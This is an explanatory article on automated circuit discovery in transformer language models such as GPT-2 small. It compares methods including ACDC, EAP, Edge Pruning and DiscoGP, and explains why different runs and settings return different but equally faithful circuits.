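# Multiple equally faithful circuits from automated circuit discovery

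## What does circuit discovery return, and when are two circuits equally faithful?

Automated circuit discovery is a group of methods for explaining how a trained language model performs a particular task. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to trace a network's behaviour to its internal parts. A discovery method searches the connections between a model's parts, using a set of example prompts, and returns a small subset of those connections. This subset, called a circuit, is an account of what the model does on the prompts. A discovery run is one execution of a method with a fixed random seed, prompt sample and settings. Different runs on the same model and task often return circuits that share few connections but score about equally well. Whether this matters depends on how researchers test a circuit and how much overlap they should expect by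 chance.

### The model as a graph

The models in question are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every token that could come next. Their main components are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. Each component takes its input from the residual stream, a running sum, and adds its output back to it. The input to any component is thus the embedded text plus the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a computational graph whose nodes are the heads, MLP blocks, input and output. An edge connects two nodes wherever the output of one reaches the input of the other, even across many layers. A circuit is a subset of these edges.

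OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) is the standard test case. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Each head is usually treated as having three separate inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what information it copies from them. Each earlier node therefore has three edges to each head. There are 31,320 edges into the heads, 1,014 into the MLP blocks and 157 into the output, which add up to the 32,491 edges reported in Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024).

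Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's average probability was 49%. Working by hand, Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Most automated methods have since been tested on IOI.

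### What it means to remove an edge

To test a circuit, a researcher switches off everything outside it and checks whether the model still does the task. Switching off is less simple than it sounds, because the receiving node expects a number on every edge. Ablation means putting some replacement value there. Let z be what a node u puts out during the run, let r be the replacement, and let i be 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Node v then receives

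sum over all incoming edges of [ i · z + (1 − i) · r ].

With every i at 1, this is the ordinary model. Three choices of r are common:

- Zero ablation sets r to 0.
- Mean ablation sets r to the average of u's output over some reference set of prompts. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but lose the repeated name.
- Resample ablation, also known as interchange ablation, sets r to u's output on a second, "corrupted" prompt. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so that the prompt no longer favours Mary over John.

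Researchers disagree about which of these counts as removal. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice, perhaps for that reason. Others object that mean ablation and resampling remove too little. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, compared what each edge carries on the original IOI prompt with what it carries after replacement. The average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.996 for resampling, against 0.597 when they swapped in an unrelated sentence. They conclude that "removed" edges may still carry much information about the task. The figures don't prove this, because two prompts that differ in a single name should produce nearly the same activations, and the small remaining difference may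 be exactly the part that the task needs. They do show that under resample ablation a circuit still receives much of the ordinary context from outside, whereas under zero ablation it has to produce that context itself.

### How the methods search

With 32,491 edges there are 2 to the power 32,491 possible circuits, so no method tries them all. The methods differ in their shortcut.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a greedy search that starts from the whole graph and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node, it ablates the incoming edges one at a time and measures how far the model's output moves from the original. If ablating an edge increases that distance by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps it. The remaining edges form the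 circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years, ACDC kept 68 edges.

The order in which ACDC visits edges can change which circuit it returns. Suppose that either of two edges can do a job alone. Deleting the first one visited has almost no effect, so ACDC deletes it. The second is then needed for the job, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had visited them in the opposite order, it would have kept the other edge. Conmy and colleagues visit later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. They list the order among the method's settings and report one task on which it changed their results.

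ACDC needs a fresh pass through the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this with a first-order approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP). For each edge they compute

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

the change in what the edge carries when the corrupted prompt replaces the clean one, multiplied by the slope of the performance measure L with respect to that edge. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this score for every edge at once. EAP averages the scores over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. The approximation is rough: on a code-documentation task in a small model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only about a quarter of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The method also scores each edge with all the others intact.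 As Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, point out, it takes no account of how one edge's importance depends on the presence of another.

EAP can also underrate an important edge if the slope is flat at the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input. This variant is called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, and five points are enough in practice. They then pick edges greedily rather than taking the top k, because the resulting circuits were more faithful. Finally, they delete any node that no longer has both an incoming and an outgoing edge.

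Edge Pruning, a method by Bhaskar and colleagues, treats the search for a circuit as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge gets a mask between 0 and 1 that blends its clean value with its corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the circuit's output close to the model's, while a penalty pushes the proportion of removed edges towards a target. At each training step, the method computes every mask from a learned parameter and a new uniform random number, using a formula that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1. After training, masks above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

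DiscoGP also learns noisy masks, but its removed edges carry zero. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) defines the training loss as a sum of three terms. The fidelity term is low when the circuit gives high probability to the answer the full model would give. The completeness term is low when the model without the circuit spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The sparsity term measures the expected number of edges that remain. DiscoGP can also mask individual weights inside the components, though studies comparing it with the other methods can restrict it to edges.

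| Method | Choices the researcher makes | Random draws in the search |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | threshold τ, metric, ablation, order of visits | none |
| EAP | number of edges k, metric, way of averaging scores | none |
| EAP-IG | as for EAP, plus number of points and selection rule | none |
| Edge Pruning | target sparsity, training loss, cut-off | initial masks, noise at each training step |
| DiscoGP | weights of the three loss terms, noise temperature | initial masks, noise at each training step |

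Chance still affects ACDC and the EAP methods, despite their empty cells, because someone has to choose the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe discovery in terms of sampling. An edge has some average importance over all the prompts that could count as the task, and a run estimates it from a finite sample of them. That estimate has an error, and the selection step can turn a small error into a different set of edges. On this view, a discovery run returns a single estimate of the circuit, usually without a margin of error.

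### Three measures of faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if the model behaves as before when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. How closely depends on the metric.

Accuracy is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit gets the answer right. For IOI, that means giving "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Méloux and colleagues report a related metric, circuit error, which is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's, whether or not the model's answer is right.

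Logit difference measures how strongly the model favors the right answer over a wrong one. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is 3.56. The hand-built circuit of Wang and colleagues came within 0.46 of that, which they report as 87% of the model's performance. To compare tasks, Hanna and colleagues rescale the measure to (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score and b and b′ are the model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. A value of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's performance, and 0 means it recovers none of it.

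Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions. If the model gives each possible next token y the probability p(y) and the circuit gives it q(y), the divergence is the sum over y of p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

These measures can rank the same two circuits differently. The invented example below groups all tokens other than the two names into one outcome and uses natural logarithms.

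| | Mary | John | anything else | Right answer? | Logit difference | KL from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | yes | 1.79 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | yes | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Circuit B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | yes | 1.79 | 1.27 |

Circuits A and B tie on accuracy. B scores perfectly on logit difference and A scores poorly. A does much better on KL divergence, because B puts almost all its probability on words that the model would seldom use. Milder cases occur in real results, such as the comparison by Yu and colleagues, where Edge Pruning and DiscoGP both reach 100% accuracy on IOI but have KL divergences of 0.032 and 0.020.

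Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence because it needs no list of right and wrong answers and can never fall below zero, whereas a circuit's logit difference can exceed the model's. In one early ACDC run on IOI, the logit difference fluctuated between 1.5 and 5.0 as the circuit shrank. Yu and colleagues object that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalizes a circuit for failing at things outside the task, and that outliers can distort averages of raw logit differences. They use accuracy instead. The two groups disagree about how much a circuit has to explain. Circuit B is no worse than circuit A at explaining how the model picks Mary over John, but it is a bad explanation of why the model produces the output it does. Accuracy is the least strict of the three measures, so a tie at 100% is weak evidence that two circuits do the same thing.

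Comparing faithfulness scores also requires fixing which edges the test keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) distinguish tests that keep only the circuit's own edges from tests that keep every outgoing edge of any component where a circuit edge starts. They report that most studies use the second, component-level kind, which keeps many edges the search never selected and so is easier to pass. "Equally faithful" is therefore meaningful only when the metric, the ablation, the prompts and the edges kept are all specified.

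### Complement accuracy, minimality and sheaves

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two separate circuits, C1 and C2, either of which can do the task alone. Each circuit is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, which means that removing any given set of components from both the circuit and the full model should reduce performance by about the same amount. C1 fails this test because removing all of its components leaves nothing of the circuit, while the full model can still do the task using C2.

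Checking every possible set of missing components is infeasible for all but very small circuits. Most later work uses a single check called complement accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the task with the circuit's edges removed and all others kept. If the circuit contains what the model needs, the complement should do no better than guessing, which is 50% on IOI. The Edge Pruning and DiscoGP results above pass, with complement accuracies of 49.9% and 49.2%. C1 would fail, since C2 would still score 100%. Passing does not show that a circuit is the only one, because another circuit may share a few edges with it, and removing those edges would disable both.

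Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing superfluous. In Wang and colleagues' version, every component must clearly affect performance in at least one situation, possibly with other parts of the circuit removed. Taken together, their criteria make the union of C1 and C2 the right answer for the imaginary model, and each component of C1 meets the minimality requirement once C2 is removed. Automated methods usually use a simpler rule, which is to keep as few edges as possible for a given faithfulness. Under that rule, C1 alone and C2 alone each rank above the union, and they tie if they are the same size.

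Zero ablation, which sets everything outside a circuit to zero, is a stricter test than patching. Yu and colleagues observed that circuits found by patching methods often fail it. For example, an ACDC circuit for IOI scored 51.6%, close to chance. They use the word sheaf for a part of the model that still performs the task under zero ablation, and their sheaves may include selected weights as well as edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses only edges, so its sheaves are circuits that pass the zero-ablation test.

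### How much overlap to expect by chance

The usual measure of structural similarity is the Jaccard overlap, which many papers call intersection-over-union (IoU). It is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Identical circuits score 1 and disjoint ones score 0. Two circuits of equal size that share half their edges score only 1/3, and a 200-edge circuit contained in a 1,000-edge circuit scores 0.2 against it.

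A low score means little without a figure for pure luck. Suppose someone draws two circuits at random, each with k of the model's E edges. Any given edge of the first has a chance of k/E of turning up in the second, so the expected number of shared edges is k²/E. The two circuits together then cover about 2k − k²/E different edges. Dividing one by the other gives an expected overlap of about

k / (2E − k).

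In GPT-2 small, which has E = 32,491 edges, two random circuits of 200 edges share 1.2 edges on average, a Jaccard overlap of 0.3%. Two random circuits of 1,000 edges share about 31, an overlap of 1.6%. The Jaccard overlap expected by chance is roughly half the fraction of the model's edges that each circuit contains.

Bhaskar and colleagues made this kind of comparison in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.87 million edges. They extracted a circuit for each of two prompting styles on the same logic task, one with 1,041 edges and the other with 1,464. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 0.4 edges on average. The extracted circuits shared 653, about 1,700 times as many, for a Jaccard overlap of 35%.

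The formula underestimates how much two working circuits should overlap. A random draw includes edges that lead nowhere, but a working circuit has to connect the input to the output, and this alone forces some overlap between any two of them. An overlap somewhat above chance is therefore poor evidence of a common mechanism, while an overlap near chance is good evidence that the circuits differ in structure. E also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate node at every token position, which gives GPT-2 small about 590,000 edges on IOI prompts. With that many edges, the chance overlap of two 1,000-edge circuits drops below 0.1%, so overlaps from different graphs are not comparable.

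### The assumption of a single circuit

Early papers describe their goal as though the model had one circuit for each task. Wang and colleagues looked for a subgraph "responsible for completing the task". Hanna and colleagues write that studies generally take a circuit to be "the minimal computation subgraph" with faithful behaviour. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a given function is located in a unique, or nearly unique, mechanism that is structurally privileged over any alternative. Makou and colleagues find the same assumption in phrases such as "the IOI circuit".

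Writing "the circuit" is weak evidence that researchers believe there is only one, and Wang and colleagues clearly recognized that there could be more, since they described a hypothetical model with two parallel circuits. The way researchers scored their methods is stronger evidence. Conmy and colleagues treated circuits that people had found by hand as the correct answer, then counted how many of their edges each method recovered and how many others it added. Syed and colleagues did the same. Both groups acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, but they treat the imperfection as noise around a true circuit. A method that returned a different but equally faithful circuit would score badly on this test.

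## How different are the circuits found with different random seeds?

A direct way to test whether a task has only one circuit is to repeat a discovery run with a new random seed. If the model, prompts and settings stay the same, any change in the circuit comes from the search. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP suit this test because both start from random masks and add new noise at every training step. ACDC uses no random numbers, but it visits the edges in a partly arbitrary order.

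### Pairs of runs

Bhaskar and colleagues ran this test when they introduced Edge Pruning. They pruned GPT-2 small with 12 seeds on each of three tasks. The target was to remove 97.5% of the edges for IOI, 99% for completing "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year, and 97% for picking "he" or "she" to match a name.

Within each task, the 12 circuits had nearly the same size and nearly the same KL divergence from the full model, so neither measure was a reason to prefer one seed to another. But their edges differed, with Jaccard overlaps mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 across the 66 pairs, compared with at most 0.015 expected by chance at these sizes. Two circuits of equal size with overlap J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges, so roughly 67% to 82% of each circuit reappeared in the other, and the rest varied with the seed. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested that some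 components may be vital and others redundant, and left open how to define a circuit when a model has redundancy.

DiscoGP runs agree much less. Chen and colleagues compared two seeds on IOI and obtained circuits of 897 and 971 edges. Both scored 100% accuracy with every other edge set to zero. The circuits shared 292 of the 1,576 edges found in either one, an overlap of 18.5%, so more than two thirds of each circuit was missing from the other. Two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 27 edges, an overlap of 1.5%.

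The same comparison on eight other tasks gave overlaps between 19.7% and 26.4%, and every circuit was at least 97% accurate. Seven of these tasks test grammatical agreement, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing". In the eighth, the docstring task, the model fills in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. Each of these overlaps comes from a single pair of circuits, which is a small sample. Chen and colleagues also ran a longer series on each task, and the circuits from the first two runs of each series overlap by 15.6% to 23.5%. On one task, the overlaps for the two pairs differ by seven percentage points.

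### Twenty runs

The longer series used 20 seeds per task. On IOI, every circuit reached at least 99.7% accuracy, and the circuits averaged 987 edges. Only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which is 0.30% of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one.

Each additional run can only shrink the set of edges common to all runs and enlarge the set found in at least one. The ratio of the first set to the second therefore falls as runs are added, even if the typical pair of circuits stays equally similar. Comparing this figure with the 18.5% for two runs does not show that the circuits have almost nothing in common.

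| Number of runs | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 292 | 1,576 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 128 | 2,183 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 64 | 3,089 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 32 | 4,752 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 20 | 6,560 | 0.3% |

Overlap can be much lower across a whole set of circuits than between any two of them. Suppose that 20 circuits all contain the same 900 edges, and that each has another 100 edges that appear in no other circuit. Any two circuits share 900 of their 1,100 combined edges, an overlap of 82%. All 20 share 900 of their 2,900 combined edges, an overlap of 31%.

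The totals set a lower limit on the average overlap between pairs of IOI circuits. Counting repeats, the 20 circuits contain 19,741 edges, of which 6,560 are distinct, so the average edge appears in three circuits. An edge that appears in n circuits is shared by n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Even if the repeats were spread as evenly as possible, the average pair would share about 120 edges, an overlap of roughly 6%. That is about 20 times the ratio for the whole series. The true average is probably higher, since the first two runs shared 292 edges.

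The 20 DiscoGP runs also look quite unlike random draws. Twenty random circuits of this size would cover about 15,000 edges, with no edge common to all 20. The twentieth would add about 450 edges that no earlier circuit contained, whereas the twentieth DiscoGP run added 82. The runs seem to select different edges from the same limited pool, about a fifth of the model's edges.

Results on the other eight tasks are similar, with between 17 and 50 edges appearing in all 20 circuits and the ratio between 0.44% and 1.03%. The circuits for these tasks vary more in faithfulness than the IOI circuits do. On one agreement task, accuracy ranged from 84% to 99% depending on the seed. Chen and colleagues repeated the series in Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size as GPT-2 small, and found 11,112 edges that appeared in at least one IOI circuit, of which 50 appeared in all of them. These circuits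 are weaker evidence because they averaged only 80% accuracy despite having more than twice as many edges.

Chen and colleagues argue that noise from random initialization can't explain the shrinking common set, because every run yields a good circuit. This is only partly convincing. Only the seed changed between runs, so it did determine which circuit the search found. The high accuracies show that the search can find many good circuits, but not that every edge in them is necessary. DiscoGP's sparsity penalty discourages unnecessary edges but doesn't guarantee their removal. If a few hundred of the 987 edges are unnecessary, the search could be choosing them almost arbitrarily, and the overlap would be low even if the necessary edges were similar across circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra edges may be noise. They also ran DiscoGP with an added penalty for reusing edges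 from earlier runs, which lowers the overlap further, but the runs without it better indicate what an ordinary user would get.

### How much behaviour the circuit must reproduce

Edge Pruning and DiscoGP differ in their ablation and training loss, among other things, so the difference in how much their circuits overlap across seeds could have several causes. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the training loss by running Edge Pruning across seeds with two losses. The original loss is the KL divergence from the full model over the whole vocabulary. The replacement is a task-specific cross-entropy loss, which depends on how much probability the circuit gives to the right answer but not on how it divides the rest among unrelated words.

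| Task | Training loss | Average edges | Average accuracy | Lowest overlap between two runs | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | cross-entropy | 320 | 98.65% | 0.064 | 0.005 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 499 | 96.95% | 0.340 | 0.008 |
| Docstring | cross-entropy | 1,749 | 99.75% | 0.109 | 0.028 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 3,428 | 88.25% | 0.344 | 0.056 |

On IOI, changing the loss reduced the share of edges that the least similar pair of circuits had in common from about half to about an eighth. The KL result of 0.340 is compatible with the earlier range of 0.5 to 0.7 because it is the lowest value rather than a typical one, and because these circuits are sparser.

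A natural explanation is that fewer sets of edges can meet a stricter target. The cross-entropy loss only requires an IOI circuit to rank "Mary" first, while the KL loss requires it to match the model's probabilities for about 50,000 tokens, including the total probability the model gives to names. Edges that help match any of these probabilities become worth keeping.

Chen and colleagues view the KL loss less favourably. They think it keeps edges that serve the model's output in general but have little to do with the task, which makes the method look more stable than it is. Both accounts predict a higher overlap under the KL loss, so measuring overlap can't show which is right. They disagree about which behaviour the circuit should explain. The model's whole output distribution is a better-defined target and gives more repeatable circuits, but someone who only wants to know how the model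 picks one name over another has to accept that many different subgraphs can do that.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the KL circuits are 1.6 to 2 times as large, and a larger circuit can keep both of two interchangeable edges where a smaller one must drop one. The chance overlaps in the table don't correct for this. Second, the comparison measures faithfulness only by accuracy, the least strict of the usual measures.

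### Arbitrary order in ACDC

ACDC returns the same circuit every time if the prompts, the threshold and the order of visits are fixed. The model's structure determines the order of the layers but not the order of the heads within a layer, which operate in parallel. Conmy and colleagues sorted these heads by number, but the numbers are only labels.

Chen and colleagues varied the order of heads within each layer and kept everything else fixed, including the threshold of 0.00398. On IOI with resample ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges. All of them contained the same 174 edges, about half of the average circuit, and 608 edges appeared in at least one. Any two of these circuits therefore share at least about 29% of their combined edges.

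Zero ablation made the circuits much larger and less alike. They averaged 2,195 edges, with 302 common to all and 6,951 in at least one, so any two are only guaranteed to overlap by 4%. Average accuracy was 90.75% with resample ablation and 87.5% with zero ablation, so these circuits are less faithful than the DiscoGP ones. The averages also don't show whether different orders gave equally accurate circuits. Chen and colleagues don't report how many orders they tried, and the common set can shrink with each additional order.

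Even so, the experiment shows that an algorithm can return different circuits without using any random numbers. This is probably because ACDC, like other greedy searches, deletes whichever it tests first of two edges that can replace each other. Since the default order is fixed, a researcher who runs ACDC twice with the default settings gets the same circuit both times, but this is no evidence that the circuit is the only one.

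### Runs that agree

The strongest contrary result in language models comes from *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026), a study of the distinction between living agents and inanimate things. The researchers used pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. They measured how strongly a model favoured about 400 to 450 nouns for people over a similar number for inanimate things. They then applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts.

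Across three seeds, circuit overlap was between 0.8 and 1.0 in all four models. The circuits also reached the same faithfulness at the same size. Random circuits of equal size recovered almost none of the behaviour, so the agreement isn't due to the test being easy to pass.

EAP-IG has no internal randomness, so each seed in this study instead selected a new set of 500 prompt pairs for discovery. This tests sensitivity to data, a different source of variation from the one tested in the Edge Pruning and DiscoGP experiments. Even so, circuits found from different prompts agreed more closely than DiscoGP circuits found from identical prompts.

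The scoring method probably accounts for much of the contrast. EAP-IG scores each edge while all the others are in place, and averages the scores over hundreds of prompt pairs. Two edges that do the same job in the same way should receive similar scores, so the ranking tends to keep both or drop both. ACDC and the mask-training methods remove edges until performance suffers, so chance differences in order or noise can determine which of the two stays. High agreement between EAP-IG runs is therefore compatible with many other circuits working equally well, because EAP-IG has no step that requires a choice among them.

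The circuits also differ in size. The animacy circuits contain between 7% and 13% of the connections in three of the models. In GPT-2 small this comes to 3,188 edges, more than three times as many as the average DiscoGP circuit for IOI, so there is more room for interchangeable edges. But the circuit in Qwen 3 4B has only 1.74% of the connections, and its overlap is in the same high range, so size can't fully explain the high overlap. Punzo and colleagues also merged the query, key and value edges between the same two components before ranking them, which removes one way two circuits could differ. The task may matter too, since none of these studies ran a mask-training method on the animacy prompts. Despite this stability, Punzo and colleagues warn against reading their circuits as complete or unique descriptions of the computation.

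Researchers can also make the circuits found with different seeds more similar by leaving out components that they are unsure belong. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classification and reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits found with 40 different seeds.

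## How much does the circuit change with sparsity, settings and discovery method?

Researchers who study the same task in the same model seldom use identical settings. They choose a discovery method, an ablation, a metric and a circuit size, and most of these choices have a reasonable alternative. Different choices lead to different circuits, which are harder to compare than circuits from different seeds because the settings can also change the circuit's size, how well it works and what task it has to perform.

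### How the ablation changes the task

An early warning came from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They listed six choices behind any faithfulness test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components or single edges
- what replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
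- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had built by hand. The original test replaced whole components with averages, at token positions that the circuit specified, and recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Scores were lower when the retest used resampling instead of averages, and also when it ablated at every position. Ablating single edges instead of whole components gave higher scores, with a median well above 100% when the test used the specified token positions. A score above 100% is no better than a score of 100%, since it means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does. This is probably because the ablation also removed edges that work against that name. Averaging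 the percentages of individual prompts also gave a much higher figure than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's.

All these scores are for one fixed circuit, but discovery methods use similar scores to decide which edges to keep, so changing the ablation can also change the circuit they find. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose exact mechanism was known because researchers had compiled it from a short program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge from the input to an attention head matters only because it carries token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave out the edge, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit has to include it.

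Conmy and colleagues tested methods that search with resampling but treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer for this model, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered it perfectly.

They concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. On IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to compute that the next word should be a name, whereas one tested with mean ablation only has to pick the right name. Two circuits found with these two ablations may differ because they perform different tasks.

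Circuits that are equally faithful under one ablation can also differ in faithfulness under another. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) compared circuits made of whole components on IOI in GPT-2 small. Circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and a third variant, EAP-GP, all recovered 100% of the model's performance when the components outside the circuit took their values from the corrupted prompt. When those components were set to zero instead, the circuits recovered 88%, 70% and 22%, respectively.

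### Sparsity and nested circuits

Every discovery method has a setting that controls how many edges it keeps. EAP ranks all edges once and keeps the top k, so its 1,000-edge circuit contains every edge of its 500-edge circuit. The Jaccard overlap between the two is 0.5, even though they come from the same ranking. In general, a circuit of a edges nested inside a circuit of b edges has an overlap of a/b. For circuits of unequal size, containment is more informative. It measures the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one, and it equals 1 for nested circuits.

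In an extreme case from Méloux and colleagues, two settings returned circuits of 448 and seven edges for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta. Their overlap was only 0.016 because the circuits differ so much in size. That value equals 7/448, so the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one.

ACDC circuits found at different thresholds need not be nested, because each deletion affects later tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that edges A and B can partly replace each other and that ACDC tests A first. Deleting A alone changes the output by 0.002 and deleting B alone changes it by 0.0005, but deleting B after A adds another 0.05. ACDC then keeps only A at a threshold of 0.001 and only B at a threshold of 0.01.

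| Threshold τ | Test of A | Test of B | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 is too much: keep | 0.0005 is acceptable: delete | A |
| 0.005 | 0.002 is acceptable: delete | 0.05 is too much: keep | B |

Raising the threshold has replaced one edge with the other without making the circuit smaller. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP learn new masks for each sparsity target, so their sparser circuits may also contain edges that the denser ones lack. When the target allows few edges, these methods may keep one direct edge instead of a chain of several edges that performs the same function slightly better.

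A modest change in threshold has a large effect on circuit size. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, at thresholds spaced about 2.5-fold apart. In Pythia-410M, three neighbouring thresholds gave circuits of 5,949, 3,444 and 2,073 edges. Even if the largest circuit contained every edge of the smallest, the two would share only 35% of their combined edges. For each model, the researchers filtered the candidate thresholds by size and faithfulness and then chose one by hand, so the size of the published circuit is partly a matter of judgement.

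### Settings within the EAP family

Méloux and colleagues tested how much the circuit depends on settings that a user of EAP might leave at their defaults. They used the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta trained to follow instructions, and three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a span of years. Three settings varied:

- **Slope.** Plain EAP measures the slope at the clean prompt. EAP-IG averages it along a line, either between the two prompts' inputs or between their internal activations. The "clean-corrupted" variant averages the slopes at the two ends only.
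- **Combination of scores.** An edge's final score can be a sum or a median.
- **Replacement value.** A removed edge can carry its value on the corrupted prompt ("patching"), an average, or a separate average for each token position.

The table shows how much each circuit overlaps with what the researchers call the median circuit, with its number of edges in brackets. On each task, the median circuit is identical to at least one of the seven circuits.

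| Setting | Greater-Than | IOI | Agreement | Circuit error on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, patching | 0.417 (23) | 0.286 (3) | 0.536 (18) | 0.20, 0.69, 0.76 |
| EAP-IG activations, sum, patching | 0.098 (17) | 0.125 (12) | 0.531 (24) | 0.20, 0.69, 0.76 |
| EAP-IG inputs, median, patching | 0.086 (10) | 1.000 (6) | 0.840 (21) | 0.20, 0.69, 0.75 |
| EAP-IG inputs, sum, average | 1.000 (28) | 0.182 (7) | 0.960 (24) | 0.19, 0.72, 0.73 |
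| EAP-IG inputs, sum, average by position | 0.298 (33) | 1.000 (6) | 0.808 (22) | 0.41, 0.82, 0.73 |
| EAP-IG inputs, sum, patching | 0.571 (16) | 0.182 (7) | 1.000 (25) | 0.20, 0.69, 0.75 |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, patching | 0.419 (16) | 0.071 (9) | 0.577 (16) | 0.20, 0.69, 0.76 |

The lowest overlap on Greater-Than, 0.086, comes from changing EAP-IG in two ways, by taking the median score instead of the sum and by patching instead of averaging. The resulting 10-edge circuit shares only three edges with the 28-edge median circuit. The sizes and overlaps in the table show that taking the median score mattered more, because it replaced most of the circuit's edges, while patching mostly made the circuit smaller. Switching to patching alone gives a 16-edge circuit that lies entirely inside the median circuit. The 10-edge circuit can therefore share at most three edges with the 16-edge one, an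 overlap of no more than 0.13, although the two differ only in how they combine scores.

Most of these circuits are not faithful. On IOI and agreement, they give a different answer from the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. On Greater-Than, six of the seven have nearly the same error, 0.19 or 0.20.

Even that tie may mean little, because circuit error depends much more on the replacement value than on the edges. With patching, every circuit tested has an error of 0.20 on Greater-Than and 0.69 on IOI, regardless of how many edges it has or which ones. Two settings returned the same six edges on IOI, but the error was 0.69 with patching and 0.82 with averages by position. This pattern would arise if the selected edges had very little effect and the score mainly measured the behavior of a model with almost everything ablated. Scoring an empty circuit the same way would test this explanation.

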